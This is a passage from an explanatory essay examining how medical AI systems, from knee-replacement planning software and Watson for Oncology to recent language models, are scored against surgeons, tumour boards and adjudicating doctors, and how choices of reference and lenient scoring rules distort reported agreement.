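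Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, tried to predict the corrections surgeons make to default plans for knee replacements. Lambrechts works for Materialise, a Belgian company that sells surgical planning software. The team had 5,409 cases from 39 surgeons, each with the default plan and the surgeon's corrected version. They wanted to save surgeons time. In one earlier study they cite, surgeons changed 91% of the default plans, and in another the corrections took about eight minutes per plan.

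### How the model learns a surgeon's corrections

The researchers built a separate model for each surgeon, using 70% of that surgeon's cases for training and the rest for testing. They described each knee with 149 numbers, including the positions of landmarks on the bones, how far the implant would stick out over the edge of the bone, and the settings in the default plan. For each of the 14 settings, the model has to learn which of these numbers help to predict the surgeon's final choice. The selection method that worked best for most surgeons, called the lasso, looks for the weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

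$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - x_i \cdot \theta)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the setting the surgeon chose for patient *i*, and *x*ᵢ holds the numbers describing that patient's knee. The first part grows when the predictions differ from the surgeon's choices. The second part adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, which removes numbers that barely improve the predictions, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. A further step fits a curved relationship between the remaining numbers and the surgeon's choice.

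The formula does not include the patient's recovery. If a surgeon always tilts the shin implant two degrees further back than the default, the model learns to add two degrees, whether or not the extra tilt helps the patient.

The researchers scored each plan by counting the steps between it and the version the surgeon had approved. One step was half a millimetre, half a degree or one implant size. The default plans were 7.13 steps away on average and the AI plans 3.76. That is a drop of 47%, but the paper reports 39.7%, probably because it averaged the surgeons' individual percentages, which counts a surgeon who changes little as much as one who changes a lot. For example, if one surgeon's corrections fall from 10 to 5 and another's from 2 to 1.8, the average of the two percentages is 30%, but the total falls by 43%. The AI plans also matched the surgeon's choice of thigh implant size in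 82.2% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the default plans, and of shin implant size in 85.0%, compared with 73.1%.

The approved plans in this test all began as default plans, and no surgeon corrected an AI plan. A surgeon with no strong view about a setting probably left it at the default. Surgeons who started from the AI plan might likewise leave more of its settings alone, so in practice they might make fewer than 3.76 corrections.

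### A plan that suits the surgeon

The gains depended on how regular the surgeon's habits were. They did not depend on the number of training cases from a surgeon (correlation −0.10), and they were largest for surgeons who made big changes to one particular setting (correlation 0.69). Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that more data helps only if the surgeon's corrections are consistent and frequent. The model learns practice style, but it cannot learn the part of a surgeon's choices that varies from day to day, which may be large. In a study they cite, five surgeons planned the same 40 knees more than once, and their agreement with their own earlier plans was moderate for two settings and poor for three.

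Surgeons disagree about where the implants should sit, so a low number of corrections does not mean a better knee. Some aim for a straight line from hip to ankle in every patient, while others try to restore the slight bow the leg had before the arthritis. For a patient with a natural tilt of three degrees at the shin, the first kind of surgeon would set the angle to zero and the second to three degrees. A model trained on either surgeon's decisions could score perfectly with that surgeon, but if the two swapped models, each would have to make six corrections to that one setting for the same patient. Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a correct plan and that their reference is the operating surgeon's judgement.

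The surgeon's own plan is the right reference if the purpose is to save the surgeon's time, because only the surgeon can say what the surgeon wants. The problem arises when a developer describes a good fit with the surgeon's preferences as good quality. Lambrechts (2019) reported on Materialise's website that AI plans for one surgeon would need 50% fewer changes, and wrote that the technology learns a doctor's preferences and uses them to provide "higher-quality pre-operative plans". In *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence based Preoperative Plans for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Lambrechts, Ganapathi and Wirix-Speetjens (2020) also call the AI plans an improvement on the defaults, but they name a more modest benefit, efficient planning.

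The 2022 paper suggests that developers could remove training cases in which the patient later reported a poor result or the surgeon abandoned the plan during the operation. This would help, but a knee can do badly for reasons unrelated to the plan, and a surgeon's overall approach could be worse than another without causing many obvious failures.

### Did the patients do better?

Some later studies followed patients after AI-planned knee replacements, but they tested other planning systems. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning*, compared 11 patients who had AI-assisted planning with 11 who had conventional surgery. After six months, the median symptom score was 15 in the AI group and 17 in the conventional group (0 to 100, lower is better). The median function score was 80 in the AI group and 70 in the conventional group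 (higher is better). Overall leg alignment was no better in the AI group.

These differences are hard to attribute to the AI. Patients in the AI group also had cutting guides 3D-printed to fit their bones, which the other group did not. The surgeons chose whom to recommend for AI planning and preferred patients with more difficult knees, so the groups differed from the start. The planning software also aimed for the same straight alignment in everyone, so even a large benefit would not show whether copying a surgeon's preferences is good for patients.

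*Reliable prediction of implant size and axial alignment* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared AI planning in 3D with the older method of laying templates over flat X-rays, in 60 patients. Function scores were better in the AI group for up to a year. But the groups also differed in the type of image used, so a surgeon planning by hand in 3D might have done equally well.

Other researchers still score the AI against the surgeon. *Accuracy assessment of an artificial intelligence model in predicting intraoperative bone resection* (Hu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's proposals with the final settings in 52 patients who had robot-assisted operations under a surgeon's supervision. These settings are a better-informed reference than a plan made beforehand, because by then the surgeon has opened the knee and felt how tight its ligaments are, but they still reflect that surgeon's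 style.

### The next step in gallbladder removal

A knee surgeon can correct a plan at a desk before operating. For gallbladder removal, researchers have tested AI models on choosing the next action during the operation, and scored them against what the operating surgeon did next.

For *SAP-Bench*, Xu and colleagues cut videos of 74 operations into 1,226 clips, each showing one of five actions: dissecting, pulling tissue aside, clipping, sealing with heat, or suctioning. They gave seven models the single frame just before a new action began and asked what should come next. The surgeon had seen the whole operation up to that point, so some disagreement between the models and the surgeon was bound to come from what the models hadn't seen.

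The videos came from two public collections. OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the first, 36.8%, and GPT-4o had the best score on the second, 59.2%. Both models are now long out of date, and the scores matter mainly for how the researchers arrived at them. About 41% of the clips in the first collection and 60% in the second show dissection, so a program that always answered "dissection" would have done about as well as the best model, and probably better on the first collection. The larger share of dissection clips may also be why the second collection looked easier.

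Xu and colleagues then asked two outside surgeons, A and B, what they would have done next. GPT-4o matched surgeon B in 38.3% of cases and at least one of the two in 58.5%. The paper reports a sample of 64 cases, but no whole number of matches out of 64 gives either percentage. For example, 24 matches would be 37.5% and 25 would be 39.1%. Both percentages fit a sample of 94, with 36 and 55 matches, so the stated sample size may be a mistake.

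The two surgeons disagreed with each other in at least 40% of cases, which can be worked out from GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o matched at least one surgeon in 58.5% of cases and surgeon B in 38.3%, so it matched only surgeon A in 20.2%. It matched B more often than A, so it must have matched only B in at least another 20.2%. The surgeons gave different answers in all of those cases. If surgeon A had taken the test with B's answers as the key, A would have scored 60% at most. GPT-4o's 38.3% is still a poor result, but it should be compared with 60% rather than 100%.

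Few papers on surgical AI report how much the surgeons or annotators behind the answer key disagree. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 papers from a leading 2023 conference and found that 98% did not report this disagreement and 80% gave no context for their scores, such as how well a human does. The team later checked 89 papers from the 2025 conference and found no systematic improvement.

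Reinke and colleagues also found that the usual margins of error are far too narrow. Researchers often treat every video frame as a separate case, although thousands of frames may show the same patient and surgeon. When the team resampled whole operations instead of frames, the margin for one measure of action recognition became 13 times wider. Even the wider margin leaves out some uncertainty, because one surgeon may have performed several of the operations, and surgeons' styles are stable.

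### When the surgeon clips early

The critical view of safety requires the surgeon to clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the area between the gallbladder's duct, the main bile duct and the liver, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. Surgeons can apply these requirements more or less strictly, because deciding when the area is clear enough takes judgment.

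That judgement lay behind the disagreement in the 2026 study described at the start, where the operating surgeon placed the clips but GPT-4o and both reviewing surgeons recommended more dissection. Xu and colleagues side with the stricter reading because it reduces the risk to the patient. They are probably right, since an injury to the main bile duct is much worse than a few more minutes of dissection. But they do not report what happened to this patient, and more dissection carries risks too when the tissue is badly inflamed.

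A model trained on videos like this one will learn to clip early when the surgeons do, and its score will rise. Both studies by Xu and colleagues also report a "relaxed" score, which can make this worse. It counts a prediction as correct if it matches either of the surgeon's next two actions. This is sensible for suction and for pulling tissue aside, which can often come in either order. But if the surgeon dissects and then clips, a model that recommends clipping immediately is also marked correct, although clipping before the dissection is finished is the mistake that the critical view is meant to prevent. In *SAP-Bench*, the relaxed rule raised GPT-4o's score on the first collection from 34.6% to 67.4%. The total does not show how much of the increase came from harmless changes of order.

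### Accepting any of several answers

When surgeons disagree, it seems fair to accept any answer that one of them gave. The difficulty is that this raises the score of every model, including one that guesses. If there are *m* possible actions, the reference accepts *k* of them, and the model names *j* different actions at random, the chance of at least one match is

$$1 - \binom{m-k}{j} \bigg/ \binom{m}{j}$$

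The fraction is the chance that all the model's guesses fall among the actions the reference does not accept. With five possible actions, as in the gallbladder studies, random guessing gives these scores:

| Actions the model names | Reference accepts 1 | Reference accepts 2 | Reference accepts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 100% |

In the 2026 study, GPT-4o named up to three of five possible actions, and the reviewing surgeons were asked for three. Xu and colleagues report that the model's list included at least one of the surgeon's choices in 93.9% to 100% of cases, and take this as evidence that the model captures clinically valid options. But two lists of three actions chosen from the same five must overlap, so a score near 100% was almost guaranteed. The lists could fail to overlap only if one had fewer than three actions.

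The same study has a less extreme example. GPT-4o's first choice matched the Hong Kong surgeon's first choice in 66.3% of cases, and matched any of that surgeon's choices in 80.6%. If the surgeon always listed three actions, random guessing would score 20% on the first measure and 60% on the second. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, GPT-4o would then score 58% on the first measure and 52% on the second, so the apparent gain of 14 points disappears. The same correction gives 50% and 46% for the Singapore surgeon.

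In *SAP-Bench*, GPT-4o's score rose 20 points when either surgeon A's or surgeon B's answer was accepted. Accepting either answer would also raise a random guesser's score, from 20% to 28% if the surgeons disagreed in 40% of cases, and to 40% if they always disagreed. Without knowing how often they disagreed, we can't say how much of GPT-4o's gain was due to chance.

The study of bent fingers, *Management of Dupuytren's Disease*, has the same problem with more surgeons and longer answers. Three hand surgeons, each with over two decades of experience, and five chatbots recommended treatment for 22 written cases. The surgeons agreed little more than chance would predict, with kappas between 0.08 and 0.22 for each pair. Gemini scored 86.4% when a match with any of the three counted as correct. It matched one surgeon in 17 of the 22 cases, another in 8 and the third in 5, an average of 45.5%.

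In one case, a 61-year-old office worker had two bent joints in one finger. One surgeon would have cut the tight cord with a needle, and the other two would have removed it in an open operation. Gemini suggested an injection or the needle first, then an open operation if that was not enough, which matched all three surgeons. The plan is reasonable, and a doctor might well proceed in stages. But the surgeons disagreed about what to do first, and Gemini's answer gets the same credit whichever of them was right.

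Gemini named 2.1 treatments per case on average. If we sort the possible treatments into six groups, a program that named two of them at random would match a single surgeon 33% of the time. It would match at least one of three surgeons 60% of the time if they had chosen two different treatments between them, and 80% if all three had chosen differently. Gemini's 86.4% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. Microsoft's Copilot named only 1.3 treatments per case and scored 40.9%.

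Accepting any surgeon's answer can also change which model looks best. Gemini and another chatbot, Perplexity, each had 30 matches out of a possible 66 (22 cases with three surgeons), so their average agreement was the same. Gemini matched at least one surgeon in 19 cases and Perplexity in 17, so Gemini scored nine points higher on the lenient score. But in the cases where Perplexity matched anyone, it tended to match more surgeons than Gemini did. The lenient score doesn't reflect this, because a treatment that one surgeon favours counts as much as one that all three favour.

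Copilot may have scored low simply because its answers were matched to the wrong patients. In the published table, its answers for cases 10 to 18 each describe the next patient on the list. For instance, the answer given for a man with a finger bent by 90 degrees is "observation", which belongs to the next patient, who has no bent fingers. If the researchers scored the answers as printed, they marked Copilot on the wrong patient in nine of the 22 cases. The study's separate scores for unanimous and divided cases are also doubtful, since no group of 22 or fewer cases can produce an accuracy of 92.0%.

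A better way to allow for disagreement among surgeons is to ask the model for one first choice, report its average agreement with the individual surgeons, and score each surgeon against the others by the same rule. If the surgeons agree with one another in 50% of cases and the model agrees with them in 48%, the model agrees with a typical surgeon about as often as another surgeon would. This comparison doesn't show whether the typical surgeon is right.

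### The newest surgical tests

Recent benchmarks deal with some of these problems. *SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from narrated teaching videos, in which a surgeon explains what is happening and why. Six surgeons checked the questions, and the researchers dropped any that a reviewer rejected, as well as any that language models could answer consistently without the video. Dropping the latter guards against the kind of score a model would have earned in *SAP-Bench* by always answering "dissection".

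Perez and colleagues also had surgeons take the test. The surgeons scored 64.9% overall, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52.2% and GPT-5.1 at 46.8%, while guessing would give 14.6%. The surgeons scored 54.8% on questions about the next step, but matched the official answer on only 35.1% of questions about the purpose of an action. Perez and colleagues attribute this to purpose being hard to infer from what is visible. Some of these questions may also have more than one defensible answer. The reviewers had the narration when they checked each question, and an explanation can seem obvious once the surgeon in the video has given it.

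*How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, November 2026) tested 17 models on seven tasks, one of which was to grade the critical view of safety in 96 cases. The answer key for this task is annotators' scores on the three requirements, so a model doesn't lose marks just because the operating surgeon clipped early. But most cases had the same scores. Three models had an accuracy of 71.2% and a kappa of 0, the same result as always giving the most frequent score for each requirement. The highest kappa was 0.08, from a model with an accuracy of 31.6%. A buyer who looked at accuracy alone would have picked a model that could not tell a safe view from an unsafe one.

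Other models made the more dangerous mistake of marking requirements as met when the annotators had not, which might lead a surgeon who relied on them to clip too early. GPT-4o-mini did this often, and its accuracy was 15.6%, less than half of what random guessing would achieve.

Maier (2026) notes in *How to Train a Surgeon?* that the only commercial models in the benchmark's agent tests and grading task were the same two small, inexpensive ones, so these results do not describe the best AI now available. Newer models may do much better. In *AnesTRACE* (2026), a test of anaesthesia decisions during operations, GPT-6 Astra was far better than Gemini 3 Pro Preview at choosing what to do. The questions in that test concern anaesthesia rather than surgery, but a gap that large makes the *SUREON* scores a poor guide to current models.

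Higher scores will be hard to interpret, however. If a new model scored 80% on the next-step questions in *SUREON*, where surgeons scored 54.8%, it might be better than surgeons at judging what an operation needs, or it might have learned from thousands of similar lectures what surgeons who make teaching videos usually do next.

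## Cancer treatment: agreement with a hospital's tumour board

Cancer hospitals commonly hold meetings called tumour boards, where specialists in surgery, drug treatment, radiotherapy, radiology and pathology discuss each patient and agree on a treatment. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a 2026 review, calls these boards the "gold standard" of cancer care.

A board's decision looks like a better reference than one surgeon's plan. A surgeon who leans towards operating has to persuade colleagues who would use drugs or radiation, and a radiologist can correct a misread scan. The hospital already records the decision, so an evaluator gets the judgement of several specialists without convening a panel.

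### How New York doctors trained Watson

The best-known system hospitals have scored this way is IBM's Watson for Oncology. Staff entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). IBM's marketing stressed how much literature Watson could search. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that the recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, and that the literature search only added supporting articles.

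STAT's reporters watched three of these doctors teach Watson about bladder cancer. The doctors had to choose a recommendation for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist said that they didn't have a randomised trial for every decision, but they had to assign the colours anyway. Later sessions added the cases of real patients from the hospital, which trained Watson on the treatments the doctors preferred, not on which patients lived longer. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to trials.

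Fortune (2018) reported that STAT had found examples of "unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" in documents. The report attributed these to training on hypothetical cases instead of real patients. IBM called this account inaccurate and out of date, and Fortune noted that no patients had been harmed.

### Why agreement ranged from 33% to 96%

Watson's advice matched doctors' decisions in about 33% of cases in an unpublished Danish study, and in up to 96% for some cancers in other countries. The Danish hospital decided not to buy Watson, which may have been sensible, but the 33% does not show that the advice was bad. Watson reproduced one hospital's preferences, so its agreement with another hospital depended partly on how similar the two hospitals were.

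*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that regional guidelines often explained the disagreements in Thailand, where agreement was 76% for breast cancer and 91% for lung cancer. In China, where the figures were 79.0% and 96.9%, the main reason for disagreement was cost. If a patient can't afford the drug that Watson recommends, the board may be right to prescribe a cheaper one, even if Watson's drug works better.

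IBM could have tested Watson on new patients in both New York and Denmark to find out whether it disagreed with doctors because its advice was bad or because local practice differed. If it had matched the New York doctors 90% of the time and the Danish doctors 33%, most of the gap would have come from differences in practice. If it had also rarely matched the New York doctors, the problem would have been in the system.

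The way researchers counted agreement also made a large difference. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared Watson with the tumour board of a hospital in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancers and reported 93% agreement. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, showed how much of this figure came from the method. The board's original choice was among Watson's green or orange options in 73% of cases, and among the green options alone in 46%. Agreement reached 93% after the board reconsidered the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, to allow for treatments that had become available since then. It did not reconsider the cases where they had agreed, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. If the board had reviewed those cases too and moved away from Watson in one in ten of them, the final figure would have been about 86%.

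Andrew Norden, an IBM executive and a co-author of the study, said in Fierce Biotech's *Study* that the study was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right. He also said that an earlier figure of 90% agreement validated the system as useful. That figure shows that Watson's advice was usually familiar to these doctors, which is a weaker claim than that the system is useful.

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies that compared Watson with tumour boards. It reported overall agreement of 81.5%, counting green and orange as agreement, although its counts by cancer stage add up to 84.2%. Among the 1,738 patients with a more detailed breakdown, the board's choice was green in 55% of cases, orange in 29%, red in 10% and not listed by Watson in 6%. A red choice is more worrying than an unlisted one, because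 Watson's trainers advised against it, whereas an unlisted treatment may simply be one that New York doctors don't use.

### Hiding which treatment came from Watson

In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that individual doctors at a Bangkok hospital had given, which made 313 pairs. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both treatments without knowing which was Watson's.

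| Panel's verdict when the treatments differed | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 53 | 36% |
| Only the doctor's acceptable | 47 | 32% |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 | 13% |
| Neither acceptable | 28 | 19% |

If the doctors' treatments had been the answer key, all 147 differences would have counted as errors by Watson. The panel rejected Watson's treatment in only 75 of them, about half. It rejected the doctor's treatment in 47, so Watson still did worse than the doctors.

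"Acceptable" meant that a treatment complied with the hospital's own practices, a definition that favoured the doctors. The panel judged treatments from 2017 and 2018 in 2019, when some were out of date, and it rejected both treatments for one patient with rectal cancer for that reason. It never examined the 166 pairs in which the two treatments were identical, so it could not have found any errors that the doctors and the system shared. IBM funded the study and employed several of its authors.

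### GPT-5.5 and breast cancer

Researchers now ask the same question of general-purpose language models, which no single hospital has trained. In *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 written summaries of 86 patients from a Romanian hospital. The model made eight decisions for each patient, four about surgery and four about other treatment. Its decisions matched the reference in 625 of 688 cases (90.8%).

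| Decision | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, hormone therapy, targeted drugs | 100% each |
| Surgery in the armpit | 93.0% |
| Removing the whole breast or part of it | 87.2% |
| Chemotherapy before surgery | 83.7% |
| Reshaping the breast during tumour removal | 82.6% |
| Reconstruction | 80.2% |

The three perfect scores were for decisions about radiotherapy and drug treatment, for which the researchers derived the reference from international guidelines and the coordinating surgeon confirmed it. The researchers had also prompted GPT-5.5 to follow international guidelines, so these scores mostly show that the model applied the guidelines as the researchers did, not that it agreed with a board. Without those three decisions, agreement falls to 85.3%.

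The chemotherapy score has a different flaw, which Dindelegan and colleagues acknowledge. The summary stated whether the patient had received chemotherapy before surgery, which was also the reference answer, so GPT-5.5 could have scored 100% by repeating the summary.

For surgery, the reference was the operation the surgeon performed. GPT-5.5 agreed with it in 295 of 344 decisions (85.8%). Dindelegan and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to choices that depend on the patient's anatomy, the surgeon's experience and the patient's wishes, and they caution that the model's answer is not necessarily wrong when it differs from the surgeon's. This is plausible for reconstruction, because the summaries left out what the patient wanted.

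The 90.8% is also the rate of agreement on individual decisions, but each patient needs a whole plan. The 63 disagreements could have involved as few as 17 patients or as many as 63, so GPT-5.5 matched the complete reference plan for between 27% and 80% of patients.

### Scoring against a guideline and a board

A second reference can show what kind of disagreement a low score reflects. Suppose a board and a guideline give different answers for 30 of 100 patients.

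| Model | Matches the board | Matches the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the guideline | 70 | 100 |
| Always follows the board | 100 | 70 |
| Misses 15 of the 70 shared answers, and in the other 30 sides with the board 15 times and the guideline 10 times | 70 | 65 |

When scored only against the board, the model that always follows the guideline looks no better than the one that misses 15 answers on which the board and the guideline agree. Its higher score against the guideline shows the difference. No model can match both references for the 30 patients on whose treatment they disagree, so a model's two scores can't add up to more than 170. Its choices for those patients show which reference it tends to follow.

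In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's recommendations with both the guidelines and the tumour board's recommendations for 30 patients at a German hospital who had undergone surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel. They loaded the relevant guidelines into ChatGPT (GPT-5.4), asked about each patient three times and took the majority answer. A surgical oncologist wrote down what the guidelines recommended for each patient. The model and the board each matched the German guidelines in 21 cases.

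| | Board matched the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model matched the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed from it | 4 | 5 |

The model and the board must have differed in the eight cases where only one of them matched the guideline. If they gave the same answer whenever both matched it, they agreed in at least 17 cases (57%) and at most 22 (73%), depending on the five in which both departed from it. Those five would also show whether the model shares the board's reasons for departing from guidelines, but we can't tell from the published counts whether the two gave the same answer.

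Krollmann and colleagues note that the model and the board tended to depart from the guideline for the same patients, and conclude that these cases were probably difficult or left room for discretion. They may be right, but an error in the reference would produce the same pattern. If the surgical oncologist misread the guideline for a patient, a model and a board that both read it correctly would both appear to depart from it. The overlap could also be due to chance, since we would expect about three shared departures if they were unrelated, and there were five (p = 0.08 by Fisher's exact test).

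Krollmann and colleagues classed 14 of the model's 90 individual answers as major deviations, but some of these were not clearly errors. In six of them, the model recommended further treatment where the guideline allowed either treatment or monitoring.

In an older study, tabulated in the review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, Lin and colleagues trained a model on tumour-board decisions about drugs for breast cancer. By the broader of two counts, the board recommended chemotherapy for 60% of patients. The model identified 93% of those patients and correctly excluded 89% of the others, which works out at 91% agreement with the board.

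The European guideline would have recommended chemotherapy for about 42% of the same patients and the American guideline for about 93%. Yet a model that followed either guideline exactly would have agreed with the board about equally often, in 64% and 63% of cases. The agreement rate doesn't show that the European guideline mostly left out patients the board would have treated, while the American one mostly included patients the board would have spared.

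### Asking the same question four times

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single comparison may not be representative. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on 107 cases of pancreatic, bile duct and related cancers from a Korean hospital's tumour board. Four models, all since superseded, chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, monitoring and further tests. Each model answered each case four times, in separate sessions.

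| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | Board agreement, first answer | Board agreement, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 48.6% | 66.3% |

GPT-4o agreed with the tumour board most often when each model's first answer was used, and Gemini did when the most common answer was used. The last column leaves out cases with no single most common answer, which makes the less stable models look better. If those cases count as disagreements, Gemini still comes first, with 71.0%.

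The board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have scored 72.0%, almost the same as GPT-4o's first answers. The models' first answers did agree with the board more than expected by chance, with kappas of 0.12 to 0.43, compared with 0 for the program. But all four models were much worse at identifying the patients whom the board sent for surgery.

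Jo and colleagues looked at the 17 cases in which every model's first answer differed from the board's. None involved a tumour that surgeons had classed as impossible to remove. Such cases were more common when the cancer was in the pancreas, when it had returned or was already under treatment, and when the board itself had recorded low confidence, although only seven cases were in that last group. The researchers suggest that the cases were intrinsically hard. The scoring rule may have added to the disagreement, because it counted only the first step of a plan. If the model recommended chemotherapy followed by surgery and the board recommended surgery straight away, the rule counted a disagreement, although both plans included removing the tumour.

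Stability is useful to measure because it needs no reference. If a model gives two conflicting answers about the same patient, at most one can match the board's decision. But a stable model may repeat the same mistake every time. Jo and colleagues had only one board decision per case, so nobody knows how often the board would have made the same decision if it had reviewed a case again.

### Does a committee remove personal preference?

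A committee averages out individual leanings only if several members have an independent view of the question. The three doctors in the bladder cancer session at Memorial Sloan Kettering each had a different specialty, and only one was a surgeon. If the other members of a board defer to its surgeon on whether a tumour can be removed, the board's answer to that question reflects almost entirely the surgeon's practice style. Adding members from the same hospital also doesn't average out the hospital's routines, because all the members share them.

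Jo and colleagues cite studies in which several tumour boards reviewed the same pancreatic cancer cases and reached notably different conclusions about whether surgeons could remove the tumour and how to treat the patient.

The same board can also change its decisions. In Bengaluru, the rise in agreement from 73% to 93% means the board revised its decision in at least a fifth of all cases, and in about three-quarters of those it reconsidered. Somashekhar and colleagues describe the second review as blinded, so the board was presumably not just deferring to Watson. New drugs and guidelines probably account for many of the changes, but a board might also decide differently on another day. To distinguish these causes, the hospital would have needed to give the board the same cases again within a few weeks, before the evidence changed.

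Boards may also change their decisions when they can see a computer's advice. The review that tabulates Lin's study also covers OncoDoc2, a French system that applies guidelines to breast cancer. Boards' decisions matched its advice in 72.9% of cases when they didn't use it and 93.4% when they did. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small 2026 study, a board saw advice from two language models after reaching its own decisions. One of its 17 recommendations improved substantially because a model had flagged a missing examination. Even if advice improves a board's decision, evaluators need the decision it made before seeing the advice for scoring.

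The treatment a patient receives may also differ from the board's decision. The patient may refuse an operation, or the surgeon may find something unexpected and change the plan. Dindelegan and colleagues used the operation performed as their surgical reference, so what they called the board's decision included any such changes.

### What the board knows about the patient

The best defence of the board is that it often has information the model lacks. The patient may be too frail for the standard drugs or may not want another operation, and the hospital may not offer a treatment that the guideline prefers. In these cases the board can be right to depart from the guideline.

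The case summaries in the 2026 studies left out a lot. The German records listed other illnesses for only nine of the 30 patients. The Romanian summaries had no field for other illnesses. Jo and colleagues recorded whether patients had family support but did not give the models this information.

Results from Watson also fit this explanation. In Bengaluru, its recommendations matched the board's less often in most older age groups than among patients under 45, and Coiera suggests that doctors may have been adjusting for other illnesses. In Bangkok, the panel rejected one of Watson's chemotherapy recommendations as too toxic for a 75-year-old with lung cancer. Watson had the patient's age, so missing information does not explain the recommendation.

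Almost any disagreement can be blamed on missing information unless someone checks. A board could write down the main reason for each decision, and the evaluator could then add that fact to the summary and run the model again. If GPT-5.5 recommends reconstruction but drops it once the evaluator adds that the patient doesn't want it, the summary was at fault. If it still recommends a drug after the evaluator adds that the patient's kidneys can't tolerate it, the error is the model's.

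## Urgent care visits and repeat prescriptions: sending disagreements to other doctors

When an AI and a doctor disagree, an evaluator can ask other doctors which was right, a step called adjudication. The panel in Bangkok did this for Watson's cancer treatments but did not review the cases where Watson and the treating doctor agreed. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) had adjudicators check a sample of the agreements too.

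The researchers studied a virtual clinic that Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, runs with K Health, the company that developed the AI. A patient first answers about 25 questions in a chat. The AI combines the answers with the patient's health record and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A doctor then talks to the patient by video and decides what to do. The doctors had to scroll down the screen to see the AI's suggestions, and the researchers do not know how often they did.

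The study covers 461 visits in June and July 2024 by adults with coughs, urinary infections, sore eyes and similar complaints. The researchers counted the AI and the doctor as agreeing only if they chose the same kind of diagnosis, the same drug at the same dose, the same type of tests and the same referrals. By this strict rule, they agreed in 262 visits (56.8%). If the doctors' decisions were the answer key, the AI would be marked wrong in the other 199.

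### Why the agreements need checking too

Four doctors, each with at least ten years' experience, served as adjudicators. For each visit, two of them independently rated the AI's recommendations and the treating doctor's decisions, and a third joined if their ratings differed by more than one level. The adjudicators reviewed all 199 discordant visits and a random 85 of the 262 concordant ones. Each of those 85 represented 262 ÷ 85 = 3.08 concordant visits, so the researchers weighted its ratings by 3.08.

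| Adjudicators' rating | AI | Treating doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

An evaluator who reviewed only the 199 discordant visits would have had to assume that the AI and the doctor were right in all the others. That would hide shared errors, such as an antibiotic that both prescribed for a viral infection. If adjudicators would rate only 90% of the concordant decisions as optimal, assuming 100% would add 5.7 points each to the AI's and the doctors' scores.

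The gap between the two scores would stay the same, because identical decisions should get identical ratings. But the concordant visits affect how large the gap looks. The AI's lead of 10 points over all 461 visits is about 46 visits. Over the 199 discordant visits alone, the same 46 visits would be a lead of 23 points, which would make the AI look much further ahead than it was for the average patient.

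A sample of 85 is large enough to reveal common shared errors but can easily miss rare ones. If one concordant decision in a hundred were dangerous, a sample of 85 would still have a 43% chance of containing none.

In about 5% of visits, the adjudicators rated both the AI's and the doctor's decisions as inadequate or potentially harmful, so the better of the two decisions was not always adequate.

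Assuming the AI and the doctor were rated equally in every concordant visit, the adjudicators preferred the AI in about 48% of the discordant visits, preferred the doctor in 26%, and rated the two equally in the other 26%. So they rated the doctor higher in only about a quarter of the AI's 199 apparent errors.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

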